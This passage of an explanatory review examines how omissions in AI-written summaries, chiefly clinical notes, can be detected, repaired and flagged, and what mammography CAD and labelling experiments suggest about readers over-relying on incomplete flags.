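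On these notes, raising the threshold for a flag brought the single prompt back to 32.2% caught and 5.2% false alarms. A hospital using the prompt would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes, after people had checked a batch of them. Fox and colleagues did not readjust the pipeline.

### When a trace of the fact survives

Both methods fail when a summary omits a fact from the section where readers need it but includes it in another. Suppose a longer summary of the hospital letter had one section on medicines and another on risks. The medicines section might omit the instruction to stop apixaban, while the risks section says that apixaban stops on 21 March because of possible bleeding. A check for that fact would find it and raise no flag, but a patient who read only the medicines section would miss it.

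Fox and colleagues built 57 test notes of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same rate as for complete notes. The single prompt caught 80 of 150 when no trace of the fact remained and 24 of 86 when only a fragment was left.

A fact that appears elsewhere in the summary doesn't count as an omission under the usual definition, and someone who reads the whole note can find it. But people often go straight to one section of a clinical note. The researchers built 61 cases overall in which a fact still appeared elsewhere, and in 55 of them the remaining mention was under a different heading. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tried it.

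The fragments are more worrying because a fragment can mislead without the rest of its statement, like the promise of going home the same day.

### Learning importance from past summaries

The pipeline relies on a model's estimate of which facts are critical. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to learn what matters from clinicians' past choices. They took 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and a clinician's summary of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled whether each sentence's content appeared in the summary directly (5.9% of sentences), indirectly (30.5%) or not at all. A smaller model then learned to predict whether a clinician would include a sentence's content, given the rest of the record.

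For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and any sentence the summary doesn't cover becomes a possible omission.

Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 summaries without knowing which system had found them. For each summary, they saw ten from OmitEHR and ten from a similar system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten and 3.3 of the other system's. Each possible omission came with an AI-written explanation, which may have made some seem more important.

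OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, around a sixth of the cost of having an LLM judge every sentence. The cost should stay about the same for longer records, because the LLM never checks more than 100 sentences.

A busy doctor can read a list of ten sentences, about half of which at least one clinician considered omissions. CARE flagged about 71 sentences for a typical hospital stay but, unlike OmitEHR, it limits the average share of omissions left unflagged.

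OmitEHR will also learn clinicians' bad habits. If doctors at a hospital rarely record who will look after a patient at home, it will probably rank that information low. OmitEHR needs thousands of earlier documents with good summaries, which a large hospital has but a small firm that wants to summarise its contracts probably doesn't.

### Changing a fact in the source

Once software has a list of important facts, it has to check whether the summary covers each one. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method, COVERAGE-TRACE, does this by altering the source. A language model can calculate how probable each word of a summary is, given the source. COVERAGE-TRACE replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, leaves the summary unchanged and repeats the calculation. The summary's probability should fall if it states the original fact and hardly change if it omits it.

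In symbols, the score of a summary *S* with *T* words or word fragments, given a source *X*, is the average log-probability

$$\ell(S\mid X)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid X, s_{<t}),$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is each word or fragment and *s*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for those before it. The test measures how far this falls when the altered source *X*′ replaces *X*:

$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X').$$

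The scores in this example are invented. Changing "left knee" to "right knee" in the hospital letter makes it contradict the summary, so the score might fall from −1.20 to −1.45 (Δ = 0.25). Changing the date of the last apixaban dose from 21 to 19 March might lower the score only to −1.21. This Δ of 0.01 suggests that the summary doesn't mention the date.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. They averaged Δ over up to three replacements for each fact. With four small open models, the chance that a summary without the fact would look more like an omission than one with it was between 0.76 and 0.83. The chance was 0.64 with the best comparison method, which checked whether the summary's text implied the fact.

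Some of this success comes from wording, because rephrasing a fact in the source without changing its meaning also made summaries less probable. With a single replacement per fact, the four models scored between 0.71 and 0.78, but only between 0.59 and 0.62 after the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing. This sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for checking summaries, which often use different words from the source. At most, COVERAGE-TRACE could take over the third step of a pipeline like the one for clinical notes.

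### Putting the missing facts back

Readers would need no cue if software could repair the summary before they saw it. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, tried this on notes of 45 rehabilitation sessions. Their software lists the medical concepts in the transcript, finds those missing from the draft note, and prompts a model to add a sentence about each, with the relevant transcript lines as evidence.

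The revised notes always included more of what the therapist had recorded. For drafts by GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model tested, the share included rose from 43% to 47%, and the largest gain for any model was seven percentage points. Hossain and colleagues describe the improvement as about one recovered fact per note.

With three of the models, revision added an average of about 35 statements per note, and an LLM judge found support in the transcript for 75% of them. The judge found no support for the other nine or so, although it may have missed evidence in a long transcript. Most of the supported additions were details the therapist hadn't thought worth recording. A reader of the revised note would gain about one fact that the therapist had considered worth recording, but would have to look for hallucinations among many minor details.

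More than half of what the therapists recorded, such as how well a patient walked, had no support in the transcript, so software that works only from the transcript can't restore it.

For now, a detector is better used to show a person a short list of missing facts. Such a list is itself an omission flag, so automatic detection makes these cues more useful without replacing them.

### Whether better models will be enough

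Some supporters of automatic checking go further and expect better models and prompts to make reader-facing cues unnecessary. The rapid progress on AbsenceBench's poems and numbers supports them, as does a comparison of two model families by Fox and colleagues. With no special pipeline, just an ordinary prompt that asked for a score and mentioned missing facts, a Gemini model caught 19% to 21% of notes with omissions, with 1% to 4% false alarms. The GPT model the researchers mainly used had caught at most 8%, with about 6% false alarms. The Gemini model could reason before answering and the GPT model couldn't, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

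More reasoning also improved the GPT model's ability to tell a note with an omission from the correct version, from 0.57 to 0.67. Better prompts than the current one may exist, because researchers have not yet used a program like GEPA to search for prompts while the model is free to reason.

Better summarising models should also leave fewer omissions to find. In the rehabilitation study, first drafts by GPT-5 Pro included 43% of what the therapists had recorded, compared with 25% for the weakest model.

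Other results suggest that general progress doesn't automatically solve the problem. The extra reasoning also made the GPT model better at spotting added and changed content, so the gap between that task and spotting omissions grew. The extra reasoning made no difference when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms, with some entries removed. Small models found the missing entries only 10% to 15% of the time. A frontier model suggested additions more readily than the small models, but at best it was no more likely to report a gap in an incomplete list than in a complete one.

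These experiments all used older models, so they don't show what the newest ones can do. A better model could plausibly learn to list and check facts without being told to, and it would then miss far fewer omissions. Someone would still need to tell it who the summary is for, since a patient and an anaesthetist need different facts.

The gap that remains is large. Suppose a hospital will accept an undetected omission in one note out of 100, 30% of draft notes have one, and software correctly repairs every omission it finds. The software would have to catch

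$$1-\frac{0.01}{0.30}\approx 97\%$$

of the flawed notes. The single prompt catches 37%, which would leave omissions in about 19 notes out of 100. If better summarising models cut the share of flawed drafts to 5%, a detector that caught 80% would be enough. To find out whether it had reached that level, the hospital would still need people to read some of the sources in full and decide what the summaries should have included.

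## Where the positions part: reliance on cues and whose judgement counts

Even the two detection methods that Fox and colleagues recommend leave most omissions unmarked. Supporters of omission flags argue that readers are better off with some marks than with none. Opponents worry that readers will check the marked passages and stop, and so find fewer of the unmarked omissions than they would have without the software. The two sides also disagree about who should decide which omissions to mark.

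### Cancers without a mark

The closest experiments on unmarked items come from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain a cancer. An unmarked cancer is much like an unflagged omission, because the reader can see it but nothing draws attention to it.

In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, CAD made no significant difference to accuracy on average. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a reanalysis in which CAD sometimes helped and sometimes harmed accuracy, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

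In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) then looked at what happens when the software is wrong. They gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases with CAD. Half had cancer, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without CAD. The table shows how often each group correctly called the patient back for more tests.

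| Cancers | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| CAD marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| CAD marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the figures for cancers with no marks at all were 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

Some of this gap may reflect differences between the readers, since Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them to groups at random. The group without CAD also did better on the cancers that CAD had marked and called back slightly more healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. Its readers may have been more willing to call patients back. But the gap was much wider for unmarked cancers (25 percentage points) than for correctly marked ones (nine points).

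Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The second could easily happen with summaries, where a doctor might notice a missing fact, see no flag for it, and conclude that it doesn't matter. The readers were instructed to examine the films before looking at the CAD output, so telling people to look first was apparently not enough.

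In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases with AI six weeks later. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In those 14 cases, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis. The readers always used AI second, but having seen the cases before should have helped them, if it had any effect. The study is small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would.

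Marks can still do more good than harm. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports higher accuracy with AI on 150 mammograms, and *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* adds that the readers' gaze covered less of the breast. Looking at less of the breast saves effort when the marks are right, but readers can miss cancers when the marks are wrong.

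### When incomplete flags do harm

Whether flags help overall depends on how many omissions they catch. Let *s* be the share of omissions with a flag, *a* the share of flagged omissions that readers find, *b* the share of unflagged omissions that they find, and *u* the share that they would find with no flags at all. Flags help if

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b>u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{u-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose readers find 50% of omissions without flags. With flags, they find 90% of the flagged omissions but only 30% of the others. A detector then has to flag more than a third of omissions for readers to find more than they would without flags. Fox and colleagues' pipeline, which flags 24.6%, would lower the share that readers find to about 45%. Their single prompt, which flags 36.9%, would raise it slightly, to 52%. CARE, which flags about 89% of omissions in consultations by its own labels, would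 raise it to 83%, though readers would have many more flags to check.

The calculation changes for a reader who would never have opened the source, because *u* is then close to zero and even a weak detector can hardly make things worse. In the invented hospital letter example, a patient who reads only the summary has little to lose from flags, whereas a pharmacist who normally reads the whole letter could lose that habit. Mammography experiments are more relevant to the pharmacist, since screening readers have to look at the image anyway.

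CARE's clinician study gives some evidence on summaries themselves, and it favours flags. Clinicians who saw flags found about 51% of the unflagged omissions, almost the same as the 50.4% of omissions that clinicians found when the interface had no flags. On these figures, *b* and *u* were about equal, so the flags did not make clinicians worse at finding unflagged omissions. However, the unflagged omissions may have been easier to find than average, which would hide a drop. Bedi and colleagues also asked the clinicians to search for missing content, which gave them a reason to keep looking that most readers wouldn't have.

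### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels on some items can change what people believe about the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines, and another group saw no warnings. Compared with the second group, the first rated the headlines with warnings as modestly less accurate and the headlines without them as more accurate. A missing warning could mean that fact-checkers had approved a headline or that they had never looked at it, and some people assumed approval.

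This inference is partly reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues prove that a perfectly logical reader should believe an unlabelled headline a little more, because fact-checkers might have caught it if it were false. The danger is in overestimating the checker. If 30% of notes have an omission, the lack of a flag from Fox and colleagues' pipeline lowers the chance to about 25%. A reader who wrongly believes that the pipeline catches 90% of omissions would put the chance at

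$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.973}\approx4\%.$$

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Labelling some true headlines "TRUE" removed the effect and slightly reversed it. Explaining the labelling may not be enough on its own, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

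A summary tool could copy the "TRUE" label by marking the source passages it has checked and found in the summary. Headlines are only a loose parallel, though, because CARE scores every source sentence, so an unflagged sentence has been checked and scored as either unimportant or already covered. A "covered" label would at least separate those two cases.

Such labels would do harm when wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

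| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were following explicit wrong advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about how readers treat unmarked passages. It is more relevant to software that wrongly marks a fact as included in the summary. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also much higher than in systems in clinical use, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Training may not protect readers much. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

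Wrong omission flags could teach readers to ignore flags altogether. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* mentions a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD marks. If about one flag in ten were correct, as with CARE on consultations, readers would also have to dismiss most of the flags they checked.

### Judging before seeing the marks

One proposed remedy is to make people record their own judgement before the software shows its marks. US rules already require radiologists to interpret a mammogram before seeing the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD), according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the idea on briefly trained students. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start, and 1,000 where they had to answer once before seeing the marks and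 again afterwards. One image in ten had a cancer.

Answering first reduced missed cancers from 29% to 21% without increasing false alarms. But it made no significant difference for cancers that had no mark, the cases most like unflagged omissions. The improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place, and part of it may not be real, because students only had to say whether a cancer was present. Anyone fooled by a misplaced mark who answered "yes" was counted as having found the cancer, whereas checking the wrong sentence in a summary would not reveal the omission.

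Answering first also made students miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. When Kunar instead let students choose whether to see the marks after answering, they chose to see them on only 34% of images and missed more cancers than when the marks were visible from the start. Readers could likewise miss omissions if a summary tool shows its flags only when they click a button.

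A strong enough warning might do more for unmarked items. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that telling people about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect in one experiment, but that a stronger message and instructions reduced over-reliance in two others. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, also suspect that bright marks on the image make over-reliance worse by capturing attention. This complicates Glassman and colleagues' first requirement, that users can notice an AI's choice, because a more noticeable flag may draw more attention away from everything else.

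### A trial that could settle it

In a decisive trial, researchers would plant omissions in summaries and randomly choose which ones to flag for each reader. A control group would see no flags. The researchers would mainly compare how often readers catch an omission when it is the only one without a flag and when nothing is flagged. Before seeing the flags, a third group could write down what they need to know.

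Readers should first use the tool for a while with mostly correct flags, so that they come to trust it as they would in ordinary use. Many summaries should be complete, and some flags should be wrong. Opening the source should be optional, and nobody should tell readers to look for omissions.

The trial should score what readers finally decide. For the hospital letter, this would be the day on which the patient plans to take the last apixaban tablet, whether or not they highlighted anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in correct decisions about unflagged omissions, the trial would need about

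$$7.84\cdot\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.6}{0.1^2}\approx384$$

readings in each group. If every reader met four such omissions, that would mean 96 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

A large fall would favour keeping the whole source in view, or withholding flags until detectors catch most omissions. If there were no fall, the main objection to imperfect flags would no longer apply. The trial should include both people who usually read the source and people who don't, because the result could differ between them.

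### How far raters agree on importance

Even a perfect trial of flags needs someone to decide which missing facts count. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade how serious it would be to get particular details of a consultation wrong, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Their *kappa* was 0.177. Kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

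Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater calls 70 of 100 details critical and the rest minor. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the details. A kappa of 0.177 would mean they agreed on about 65 details, and a kappa of 1 would mean they agreed on all 100.

With a written rubric for grading severity, two models reached a kappa of 0.662, which means agreeing on about 86 details in this example. The rubric probably explains only part of the improvement, because Fox and colleagues also changed the models and the details. The first pair were successive versions from one family and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. The rubric also changed the grades, since one family's grades with and without it agreed only moderately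 (kappa 0.39), and both models in the second pair graded more severely with it.

People could apply the rubric fairly consistently too. A clinician with no other part in the research graded 12 findings from real AI scribe notes, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

Two clinicians who labelled the same 15 consultations for Bedi and colleagues gave 791 of 826 sentences the same importance label. They agreed much less about omissions. One found 27 and the other 31, and only 21 were on both lists. Because omissions are so rare, a few differences over importance or coverage can change a large part of the list.

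Those few differences determine whether CARE appears to work. With the same flags, CARE left an average of 6.7% of each consultation's omissions unflagged by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% limit. There were only 15 consultations, so one whose omissions all go unflagged adds 6.7 percentage points to the average, and the gap is equivalent to about two such consultations. On 16 longer records of hospital stays, the two clinicians' labels gave almost equal results, 9.9% and 9.7%.

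This is a reason to distrust any precise omission rate from a small sample, and it weakens the case for letting software alone decide what is important. It supports keeping the source in view so that readers can overrule the model's ranking. But it doesn't make flags useless, because the clinicians agreed about most sentences and about more than half of the omissions either one identified.

### Four ways to choose what matters

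**A fixed rubric** makes decisions consistent and lets others inspect and challenge them. It suits automatic detection best, because a detector needs a stable target. But two raters can agree perfectly when applying a rule that is wrong for a particular reader. A rule that every medicine is critical would treat "You take apixaban" as critical even for the patient, who already knows it.

OmitEHR learns from **past practice**, which requires no written rules and captures judgements that experts might struggle to explain. This is also a reason to favour automatic detection, at least in organisations with thousands of good summaries. CARE relies less on past practice, through the human-written summaries that guided GPT-5's labels. Both systems learn what earlier writers kept for their readers, which may not suit a new reader with a different task.

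**Asking the reader's purpose** addresses this. An anaesthetist could ask for everything that affects bleeding or breathing, and a patient for everything they must do before the operation. Answering might also make readers more alert to gaps, as rating attributes beforehand did for shoppers in Kardes and colleagues' experiment. This remedy fits well with omission flags. It also gives a reason to doubt that better general models will be enough, since even a better model would need information about who is reading. But people can't always name what they need, so the software would have to interpret a request such as "food and tablets" broadly.

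**Letting the reader set how much is flagged** is the easiest of the four to add to CARE. Bedi and colleagues tested limits from 5% to 50% on the average share of omissions left unflagged, and the measured average stayed within each limit. A cautious reader can choose a low limit and accept more flags. But the setting changes only the number of flags, and the model still ranks the sentences, so an anaesthetist who wants to see "You take apixaban" might have to accept several flags about the car park and visiting hours. A reader who chooses fewer flags also leaves more omissions unmarked, where over-reliance could do the most harm.

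A hospital department could combine these methods by having its own clinicians label a set of documents for a stated purpose and then calibrating CARE to those labels. The department would still have to settle disagreements between its clinicians, but CARE would apply the department's standard instead of GPT-5's.

To test which remedy works best, researchers need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on another rater's opinion. They could give people with the same task a summary with or without a particular fact and see whether the fact changes their decisions. A fact that changes many patients' decisions but few anaesthetists' would be important to the patients. The researchers could then have each remedy flag the same number of sentences and count how many decision-changing facts those sentences include for each group.

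If readers with the same purpose mostly need the same facts, asking readers for their purpose should work better than using a single rubric. If their needs differ almost as much as those of readers with different purposes, no shared standard will suit them all, and they will need more control over the flags or easier access to the full text.
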